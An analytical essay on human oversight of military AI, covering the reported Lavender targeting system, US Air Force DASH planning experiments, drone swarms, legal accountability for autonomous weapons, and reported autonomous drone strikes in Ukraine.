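The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, this figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, after which the army approved its extensive use. If one in ten names on the full list was wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. It also leaves out relatives, and the officers said that the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present.

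The 20-second check could do little about such errors. It would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas. Spending two minutes confirming that the target was male would have been no better. A useful check has to look for the mistakes the system makes, which in this case meant reading some of the intelligence about the man.

The Israeli army rejected the account in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not provide a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, with a separate assessment of the expected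 military advantage and civilian harm for each.

The two accounts contradict each other about what the software did. They are easier to reconcile on how long people spent reviewing targets, because the statement describes what the directives required and gives no times. An army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on it. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims.

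Later work has criticised the system further but has not settled that dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully assess the reports without access to the army's systems. The September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* discussed an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. After the release of *NAZA*, a film about the war, the army again insisted that highly trained people decide on targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Records of how long each reviewer had a file open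 would be better evidence than more denials or anonymous accounts.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Very short reviews make this possible. Each strike has its own file and approval, as the law seems to require, but if the reviewer only confirmed the target's sex, the real decision was the earlier one to accept a 10 per cent error rate across all targets.

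### Planning at machine speed

The best-known measurements of how much time AI can save a military staff come from the US Air Force, which began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in April 2025. Software teams, mostly from companies, get about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* describes the first experiment, in which battle managers worked through a simulated scenario without the tools, then through similar ones with them.

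| Experiment | Task | People without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Choose possible actions, such as attack or rescue | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid options |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan whole sequences of actions | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans valid | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |

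The gains in speed are too large to be explained by the design of the experiment, even if practice helped the battle managers in DASH 1 do a little better the second time. The evidence on errors is less clear. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). One error was proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports.

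Both descriptions can be true if the human plans were often bad too, and DASH 3 suggests they were. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force press release by Henley, reports that fewer than half of the human plans were viable and tactically valid. That is a serious point in favour of the software. But the release compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2. Nearly all the figures come from the Air Force or its officers, and the releases don't give the number of participants or explain who judged the plans.

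DASH measured how quickly software produces plans, but the published results do not include how long a person needs to find the bad ones. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander would need 33 hours to look at each of one company's solutions for 20 seconds. She needs only one good plan per problem, so she can ignore most of them, but only if she relies on the software to rank a good one near the top. Subtle errors also take more expertise and time to notice than obvious ones.

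Planners in the experiments also received their targets rather than choosing them. A tool that picks the right aircraft and weapon in eight seconds has not checked whether the target is a school, so the time it saves does not justify shortening that check.

A follow-up in May 2026 combined three kinds of tool. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. The team therefore used the time it saved to do more taskings, at roughly ten minutes each. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a release on a later DASH, gives no figures for speed or errors, but reports that the scenarios are moving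 towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These will test human judgement better, though it will be harder to decide what counts as an error.

### Missiles and swarms

Sometimes there is too little time for anyone to check each case, however many analysts a force employs. If 200 missiles arrive within a minute, an operator who must approve every interception has 0.3 seconds for each. The Jerusalem Post cites Israel's Iron Dome, which launches an interceptor, or recommends a launch, when a rocket's path threatens a protected area. People decide beforehand what counts as a threat and when the system should fire.

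A preset rule for intercepting rockets is easier to justify than one for attacking people in a city. Radar can measure a rocket's path, there are usually few civilians in the air, and failing to fire can also kill. The operator can still judge whether the rules suit the present situation. The Patriot crews of 2003 could not have deliberated over each radar track, but their commanders had days to notice that the rules did not suit a sky full of allied aircraft.

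Large numbers of drones raise a similar problem. According to the Jerusalem Post article, a soldier who approves every strike by five drones is clearly in control, but with 50 or 100 drones the role is more symbolic than real. If each drone found a possible target every ten minutes and the soldier did nothing but review them, the soldier would have an average of two minutes per target with five drones, 12 seconds with 50 and six seconds with 100.

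| Drones | Possible targets in ten minutes | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 50 | 12 seconds |
| 100 | 100 | 6 seconds |

These averages overstate the time available for each decision, because several drones flying over the same column will send approval requests at once. The number of drones is a poor limit by itself, because the rate of requests also depends on how often each drone finds a possible target. A hundred drones that each find one a day produce a request about every 14 minutes, while five drones over a busy road may produce one every few seconds. A force should therefore limit the number of decisions per hour and make the drones hold their fire when requests exceed that limit.

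Approving a whole swarm's mission at once reduces the number of approval requests, but the commander then has to understand how the drones will behave together. Devitt suggests simulating the swarm at full speed with many different risks, and using the range of results to write guidance for the swarm.

### Accepting delay

The command models offer two ways to make time for judgement. A force can accept a delay before an attack so that people can notice what the machine missed, or it can deliberate before the launch. SYNTHComm began with the first approach, then dropped the requirement to approve every attack. Its creators later moved partway back towards the first approach.

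In a 2021 book, an author whom Abraham identifies as the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 complained that a "human bottleneck" slows the finding and approval of targets. Woodcock and Dorsey reply that friction gives people room for doubt, verification and legal assessment. They are right that removing every pause also removes the chance to raise doubts, but people may not take that chance, as officials reportedly did not before the Minab strike.

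Delay can also endanger the commander's own troops. While a lawyer considers the column of trucks, it may reach the guns that are shelling them, and their lives count too. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on who created the time pressure. An incoming missile forces a decision within seconds, but a man asleep at home rarely does. An army that reviews his file for 20 seconds has usually created the time pressure itself, by demanding more targets than its staff can check. It can fix that by hiring more analysts or attacking fewer targets.

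The law could weaken this distinction over time. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once a fast tempo becomes normal, only quick checks will be regarded as feasible precautions. A force could then excuse poor verification by pointing to the speed it had chosen. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised the same worry, saying that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time available to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

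### Deciding before launch

Devitt argues for the second answer on the grounds that training can speed up only some ethical decisions. Deciding whom to give first aid to can become a habit with practice, but deliberate reasoning cannot speed up in the same way. Her directive therefore moves that reasoning to before the launch, when commanders still have time to change their minds.

The weakness of an early judgement is that it rests on older facts. If the chance of an important change, such as a bus joining the trucks, is a constant *p* each hour, the chance of no such change after *t* hours is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The table uses invented rates of 2 per cent an hour for a road and 0.01 per cent for a fuel depot.

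| Hours since the decision | Road: nothing important has changed | Depot: nothing important has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.99% |
| 6 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 62% | 99.8% |
| 72 | 23% | 99.3% |

After three days, a decision about the depot is nearly as good as a fresh one, but one about the road is probably out of date. If the commander will accept no more than a 10 per cent chance of an important change on the road, the weapon has to stop after about five hours. These estimates assume a constant rate of change, but in reality the rate rises on market days and after the first explosion, when people flee or come to help the wounded.

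Deciding early therefore suits missile defence better than long patrols. A commander can review the rules for an air-defence battery every morning, but an underwater vehicle may be away for weeks, and by the end its orders rest on information that is weeks old. Slow missions do often leave time to consult a human, however. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that switches from autonomous to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. This works only while the vessel has a communications link and can recognise that something has changed.

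Target files can long predate the missions that use them. A former US intelligence analyst, whose testimony Woodcock and Dorsey summarise, said that rules required a fresh check of each developed target every three to five years, and that many records in the database had gone years without one. If 1 per cent of buildings change use each year, about 49 of every 1,000 five-year-old files will be wrong, and about 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old files. Two more hours discussing the old file will not reveal these errors, but a few minutes with a new image might reveal many of them.

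Forces can often divide the work to take advantage of this. Before launch, the commander and her lawyers can decide which trucks are worth attacking, how much civilian harm would be excessive, and what should stop the attack. Just before the attack, someone with a live picture only has to check whether any of the conditions for stopping it have appeared. That person should be able to stop or postpone the attack but not to loosen the limits, because loosening them would reopen the questions that needed the most time.

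## Who answers when a system acts within its limits and still does wrong?

Good limits and a last check before the attack make wrongful deaths less likely, but some will still happen, and the weapon may have stayed within every limit when they do. Under existing law, a court can punish the person who launched the attack, or a superior who failed to prevent a crime, and the state may have to pay compensation. Each form of responsibility has its own legal test, so a state may have to pay for a death even when no court can punish anyone for it.

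### Precautions, intent and compensation

The duty to take precautions comes from Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to verify targets as far as feasible, refrain from disproportionate attacks, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

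Whether an attacker has complied with Article 57 depends on the precautions they took, not on the outcome. A commander who took every feasible precaution has complied even if civilians die.

Breaking a rule of the law of war is not automatically a war crime, because most war crimes also require a particular state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person must normally mean to cause a consequence or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeals judges have read this awareness test as requiring virtual certainty. Other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the UN mission applied that standard to the Minab strike. Carelessness alone does not meet either standard. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) therefore warns that an autonomous weapon could sink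 a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone being criminally liable.

State responsibility does not generally depend on intent. Under the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*, a party that violates the law must pay compensation "if the case demands" and is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that it is difficult to attribute a machine's unpredictable behaviour to a state when no human directed it. This seems to be the smaller problem, because soldiers launched the machine and the state is responsible for their actions.

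Proving a violation and collecting compensation are harder. Mako points out that state immunity blocks many claims and that the system's design and training data may be classified. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, describes compensation in the law of war as "depersonalized". Human rights law allows the injured person to bring the claim and receive the money, but the law of war does not. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, find that even civilians harmed by unlawful attacks often receive nothing.

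### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* distinguishes two ways commanders can be criminally responsible. A commander who orders a crime is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility in the narrower sense covers a commander who fails to act when subordinates commit crimes.

Suppose a colonel hears that one of his platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, he is guilty if he had effective control of the platoon, knew or should have known about the shootings, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The Case Matrix Network's guide to these elements also lists causation, which means the crimes must have resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

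If an autonomous weapon replaces the platoon, there may be no crime for the colonel to answer for, because command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed one and a machine cannot have the necessary intent. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* also requires commanders to punish offenders where necessary, but a commander can only withdraw a faulty weapon from service or have it repaired. Effective control is also difficult to apply, because the colonel can influence his soldiers throughout the operation but has almost complete control over the weapon until launch and perhaps none afterwards.

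Mako acknowledges that the doctrine of command responsibility presupposes control over subordinates and hardly applies to machines that operate independently. He still wants to use it against commanders who deploy a weapon when they knew or should have known that its targeting had serious defects. This is a sensible rule, but it would probably need new legislation, because Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed by "forces". The rule is attractive because the "should have known" standard would cover careless commanders who escape liability under the ordinary mental element. States may resist it for the same reason.

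The existing doctrine still works between people. If a captain commits a war crime by repeatedly launching a weapon at a road she knows is full of families, the colonel who learns of it and lets her continue may be guilty too.

### The argument for limits set in advance

If nobody can punish the machine, responsibility has to rest on what people decided before the launch. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that those decisions are enough. He thinks a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can watch or recall, and can remain clearly responsible for what it does.

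He first rejects the demand that a person control each attack. Like DiNapoli, he points out that states already use automatic defensive weapons. He adds that the demand could also rule out weapons that scatter several warheads over an area, since nobody controls where each one lands.

Next, Wood argues that people can control things through devices that have no information about their reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when a colleague is coming who has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is too cold. In a second version, the thermostat learns to adjust the temperature to how warm Wood feels, and it cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. Wood says he controlled the thermostat and simply forgot about his colleague, even if he could change the settings only early in the morning.

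Commanders can control a weapon by adding limits in layers. The first is hardware. A weapon carrying one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The second is time and place. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations and cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its commander can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. The third is the target settings, which determine which sensors have to agree, how confident the software must be, and which markings rule out an attack.

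Each layer removes possible outcomes, until the weapon does little except what its user wanted. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". If a soldier decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square and the weapon does it, those attacks are the soldier's. An attack on a bulldozer that the soldier knew might be there is also the soldier's, just as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building used by enemy gunmen is responsible for the risk to anyone else inside.

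He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, where people defer to the machine's judgement. His main example is decision-support software, because it makes a recommendation before the person has thought about the case. On this view, an autonomous weapon can leave responsibility clearer than a target list that a person approves. The Minab strike gives this comparison some support, since a person probably approved the target without knowing what the building was.

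### How well the argument holds

Wood shows that someone can be responsible without live oversight. But his idea of control is broad enough to include terrible uses of a weapon. He writes that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and is using it in a criminally negligent way. This makes it easy to identify the responsible person, but a promise of meaningful human control then gives civilians little protection, and they have to rely on Article 57 instead. The example also fits poorly with Wood's later requirement that users be competent and able to foresee the outcome reasonably well.

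The comparison with a grenade is weaker for weapons that stay in the air for hours, because very little can change in the seconds before a grenade explodes. Wood accepts that more extensive precautions are needed as the distance in time and space grows, and for a long patrol over a road they may have to be so extensive that the attack is no longer practical.

Wood also expects reliability to rise when several kinds of sensor have to agree. In the earlier example of a road with 4 military vehicles and 36 civilian ones, the weapon could have two sensors, each of which detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones.

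| Two sensors must agree | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 3.6 | 0.09 | 2% |
| Two of the 36 civilian vehicles are bulldozers that fool both sensors | 3.6 | 2.1 | 37% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, adding a second sensor greatly reduces the 32 per cent rate of wrong attacks with one sensor. Two bulldozers that always look and sound like tanks are enough to cancel that improvement. Wood suggests adding a camera where military and heavy civilian vehicles mix, which helps if the camera can distinguish them. The commander therefore has to know whether her sensors make the same mistakes, not just how many sensors she has.

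Wood states three assumptions: that the people involved act in good faith, that they are competent, and that the weapon does not learn in the field. He defends the first by saying that there is no point in studying the rules if people ignore them all. But many failures lie between good faith and contempt for the law, as when hurried staff dismiss a warning. The third assumption excludes the learning machines for which Matthias and Sparrow first described a responsibility gap.

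The distinction between his two kinds of system can also disappear before launch. A will-extending weapon is supposed to carry out the commander's judgement. If targeting software recommends the map square and the type of vehicle, and she accepts both in 20 seconds, she has already handed that judgement to the software.

### Four ways to hit a bus

Suppose a commander sends a weapon that has no radio link to attack military trucks on a stretch of road, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. In the table below, "culpable" means at fault and possibly deserving of punishment, and "liable" means having to pay. Someone who only has to explain has done nothing wrong but owes the families and an inquiry an honest account.

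| What happened | Culpable | Liable | Merely explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon broke its limits | Anyone who hid the defect or should have found it | The state, if it failed to take precautions such as proper testing | A commander who relied on sound tests |
| It obeyed careless limits | The commander, and perhaps superiors who allowed it | The state | Technicians who accurately reported the weapon's error rate |
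| It obeyed careful limits, and the harm was unforeseeable | Nobody | Nobody under present law | The commander and the testers |
| The limits were right at launch, but the situation changed | Anyone who learned of the change and could have stopped the attack but did not | The state, if someone failed in that duty | The commander, if nobody could have known or acted |

When a weapon breaks its limits, for example by leaving its assigned area, the inquiry should start with the tests. If a contractor concealed a known fault in the boundary software, a national court might convict its managers of fraud or negligence. A war-crimes conviction would be unlikely unless they knew civilians would die. If the armed forces skipped reasonable tests, the state should pay for failing to take precautions. A random hardware fault after thorough testing probably involves no violation, which leaves the families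 in the same position as in the third case.

The mental element matters most when the limits are careless. If a weapon with one sensor has a 5 per cent chance of flagging each of 36 civilian vehicles on the road, and the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84 per cent. A commander who knew this and launched anyway broke Article 57 and was reckless. She might also be liable under the test in Crootof's *War Torts*, which is whether the person deploying the weapon foresaw a reasonable likelihood of civilian harm. But the International Criminal Court might acquit her, because 84 per cent is not virtual certainty.

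If the commander never asked for the error rate, she was negligent. The state still has to compensate for the violation, and a military court might convict her of dereliction of duty, but she has probably not committed a war crime. A legal rule that treats ignorance more leniently than knowledge gives commanders a reason not to ask. Armed forces can remove that reason by requiring commanders to record the expected number of wrong attacks before they sign the limits.

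In the third case, suppose the weapon had passed realistic tests, police had closed the road, and the mission lasted half an hour. A bomb had just destroyed the bridge on the bus's normal route, and the driver went around a barrier to get his passengers out. Nobody is at fault. Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, a later article with the same main title, explains that the law allows individuals to be prosecuted for serious violations and requires states to make reparations for wrongful acts, but holds no one liable for harm that was lawful and unintended.

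Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, likewise thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He sees this as a gap in enforcement, but punishing her would be unfair if the harm really was unforeseeable. Any commander can claim that it was, however, and the claim is hard to check when the state holds the test results and the weapon has destroyed its own record. The armed forces should therefore have to show why they expected the road to be empty, and an inquiry should doubt the claim if they cannot.

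The fourth case concerns the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Article 57 does not specify who must do this, but the duty can only fall on people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. Suppose refugees start using the road two hours after launch. If an observer sees them and can recall the weapon, he must do so. A liaison officer who leaves an aid agency's warning unread may be culpable even though he did not operate the weapon.

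If nobody could have known, or there was no way to stop the weapon, investigators have to examine the decision to launch it. The limits for a three-day mission would probably be out of date before it ended, at the rate of change assumed earlier for a road. A commander who launched such a mission cannot plausibly say that the change surprised her. She was careless when she set the limits, because she gave them no suitable expiry time. She also chose a weapon she could not recall. If a similar one with a radio link was available, the duty to take precautions in the choice of weapons may have required her to use it.

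### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Reports from the war in Ukraine describe two attacks by drones that apparently chose their own targets. Ukraine carried out one against Russian soldiers in 2024, and Russia carried out the other in a Ukrainian city in 2026.

Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the first attack to New Scientist, and his account became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024, near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. According to dev.ua, ten quadcopters were programmed to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. The drones sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy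 as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence of these deaths. It adds that the defence ministry's current rules ban fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage. If the same rules applied in 2024, the test broke them, even if it was legal under international law.

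None of the known victims was a civilian, so there is no reported wrong to assign to anyone. The limits are still worrying because, if "everything" is accurate, they restricted the area and, through the batteries, the time, but did little to restrict the type of target. Such an attack would depend almost entirely on the area containing only lawful targets. It would also endanger wounded soldiers and those trying to surrender. Investigators would need to know what the model could recognise, whether any residents were still there, and who had checked. If nobody had checked and a resident had died, the limits would clearly have been set carelessly.

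Nobody has published an account of what each of the ten drones hit. The crews who inspected the area afterwards could see some of the results, but not what the drones had detected. Small Wars Journal warns that attacks without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

The second attack killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. This drone was Russian, though some discussions conflate the two cases. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Operators had sent the drone towards a specific petrol station, where it was apparently supposed to identify propane tanks on its own. It failed to get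 around a building near the station and exploded.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly good, though it comes mostly from Ukrainian officials and experts. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that it flew in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The one in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code showing which kinds of target it was trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article did not show the one that killed the three people.

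Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This makes the case look more novel than it is, because a gunner who shells a building also selects no victim. The main legal question is whether the petrol station was a military objective. Under the Protocol, it was one only if it made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. If it was not a military objective, the people who deliberately chose it were planning to attack a civilian object, and they are culpable regardless of how the drone found the tanks.

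Even if the station did supply Ukrainian forces, the planners still had to consider the people likely to be around a petrol station in a city and the chance that an experimental drone would crash short of its target. The deaths came from a navigation failure, and no published evidence suggests that the software mistook people for tanks. The machine did not complete its task, but the limits set for it were also careless at best, and it would be hard to describe the harm as unforeseeable.

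Investigators could learn from the wreckage what the machine was looking for but not who gave the order, and Russia is unlikely to hand over that person. Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests by late August 2026.

### Paying without proof of fault

The Zaporizhzhia families need existing law enforced more than they need new law. New law would matter most in the third case, where nobody did anything wrong and the victims receive nothing. Crootof's remedy is based on tort law, the part of domestic law that makes people pay for harm they cause, often without having committed a crime.

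Her two versions of the proposal differ on this point. The 2016 article *War Torts* defines war torts as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. This removes the need to prove anyone's criminal intent but still requires a violation, so it would not help the passengers on the closed road. The 2022 proposal would cover them because it would also make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

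This would also give states a financial reason to be more careful than the law requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon causes an average of 0.2 lawful civilian deaths per mission, and that a better radio link costing $50,000 per mission would halve that number. Under present law, the state saves nothing by buying the link. If it had to pay $1 million for each death, the link would save it $100,000 per mission, twice what the link costs. At $5,000 per death, the link would save only $500, and the state could more cheaply make the payments and carry on as before.

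Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability without fault is likely to upset the existing balance of powers and interests in the laws of war. A defender might put more guns among civilians because the attacker would have to pay for any harm. A poor country fighting off an invasion might also face bills it cannot afford. An international fund could spread the cost, but if contributions did not depend on how many civilians each state harmed, states would lose the incentive to buy the radio link.

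These are good reasons to design the scheme carefully, and perhaps to begin with autonomous weapons, where a state has deliberately accepted errors that nobody can correct during the attack. But that narrower scheme would treat victims unequally, since a family whose child was killed by an ordinary shell would get nothing. To avoid paying, a state might also deny that its weapon was autonomous.

### Duties on developers

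Liability could also fall on the companies that build these systems. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the latest draft rules from the UN expert group for giving technology companies no responsibility. Mako would divide liability among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each controls, and would require testing and certification before deployment.

These duties would be most useful when a weapon breaks its limits. The developer is best placed to find a defect in the boundary software. A duty to disclose test failures would give the commander a fair chance to set safe limits, and would make it harder for her to claim that she could not have known.

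The third case would require strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not negligent. An article from Rethinking SLIC suggests this liability might extend to programmers and manufacturers. It also describes joint and several liability, which makes each defendant responsible for the whole sum and lets the defendants divide it among themselves. Victims would not have to work out which of twenty contractors caused the error. But a supplier to the armed forces would probably add the expected cost to its price, so taxpayers would pay in the end. It is simpler for the state to pay the families directly and recover the money from a supplier at fault.

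Not every company in the supply chain can control the risk. The computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each and are also used in civilian robots. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that they are not sold in Russia but are available through resale markets, and Nvidia says it cannot track each device. It makes much more sense to place a duty on the people who trained the software to find propane tanks than on the maker of a general-purpose computer, although in this case the people who trained the software may be as far out of a court's reach as the officer who chose the petrol station.

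## Why does the tension persist?

Armed forces could adopt many safeguards without inventing anything. A commander can record the expected number of wrong attacks before she signs the limits, and an analyst can check an old file against a new satellite image. But each safeguard takes time or money, or limits freedom of action, and the people who could require it often benefit from leaving it out.

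### Rivals and restraint

At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a declaration of shared principles, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The United States and China declined to sign, although the declaration was not binding. BTW Media reports that Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", because states that favour responsible use fear falling behind rivals that ignore it.

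The term comes from game theory. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to require careful human checks before attacks. The invented numbers below show the value of each outcome to the first state, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps checks | Rival drops checks |
|---|---|---|
| First state keeps checks | 3 | 1 |
| First state drops checks | 4 | 2 |

The first state gains a point by dropping its checks, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop their checks and end up with 2 points each, though each would have had 3 if both had kept them.

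This result assumes that checks give a force no military benefit. If unchecked systems shoot down friendly aircraft or waste missiles, and those mistakes lower the state's payoff by more than one point, the state does better to keep the checks whatever its rival does. The Patriot shootings of 2003 show that such mistakes happen. Mistakes that mainly harm foreign civilians, like the one at Minab, affect a state's decision much less unless somebody penalizes the state for them.

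Officials believe that speed matters. In 2020 the head of US Northern Command, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, told senators that people should move from being in the loop to being on the loop so that forces could decide "at the speed of relevance". Humans would keep the key ethical decisions. By 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli quotes both men. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a related argument that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

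These statements are good evidence that the pressure exists, but weak evidence that the side with less oversight wins. Some of the boldest predictions also come from people with a financial interest in military AI. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* cites Alex Wang, then head of Scale AI, who wrote in March 2025 that armies run by AI agents would win before weaker opponents knew the fight had begun. His company had a Pentagon contract for AI planning software.

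Rivals could escape the dilemma by agreeing to keep their checks, but each would need to verify that the other was complying. That is harder with software than with missile silos. A Patriot looks the same from outside in manual and auto-fire modes, and an update could remove a drone's approval step overnight. According to Project Ploughshares, the United States and China have had some dialogue on military AI but have little mutual trust and no binding agreement.

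### The cost of a radio link

The Pentagon has known about the problem of jamming since at least 2012. Its directive on autonomous weapons that year, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failures that could make a weapon hit an unintended target. An enemy can therefore cut the link needed for live oversight, and can also deceive the weapon once it has lost contact with its operators.

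How much a requirement for live human approval hampers a force depends on the weapon and the target. Suppose an enemy jams the link in 60 per cent of missions, and a drone that loses contact may not attack. Only 40 per cent of the drones can then complete their missions, so the force needs on average 2.5 drones for each attack. If a drone costs $1,000, live approval adds $1,500 per attack, which a rich country can easily afford. The added cost is much higher for a large missile, and sending another drone doesn't help if the target will be gone before it arrives.

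The Russian drones that flew over Zaporizhzhia had no radio link for Ukraine to jam. Their designers may have omitted the link because of jamming, but doing so also saved weight and made the drones harder to detect.

### Budgets for speed

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is supposed to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Before then, its planners must tell the services how to create careers in robotics, consult Congress about the command's powers, and send the president a nominee to lead it. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the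 memo.

None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or human control. They are early administrative deadlines, so testing may come later, but the mission statement also stresses speed, scale and low cost. Similarly, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

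The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed a two-thirds cut to the office that oversees operational weapons testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate committee wants the same office to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Other checks have shrunk too. The Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff before Minab, and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers.

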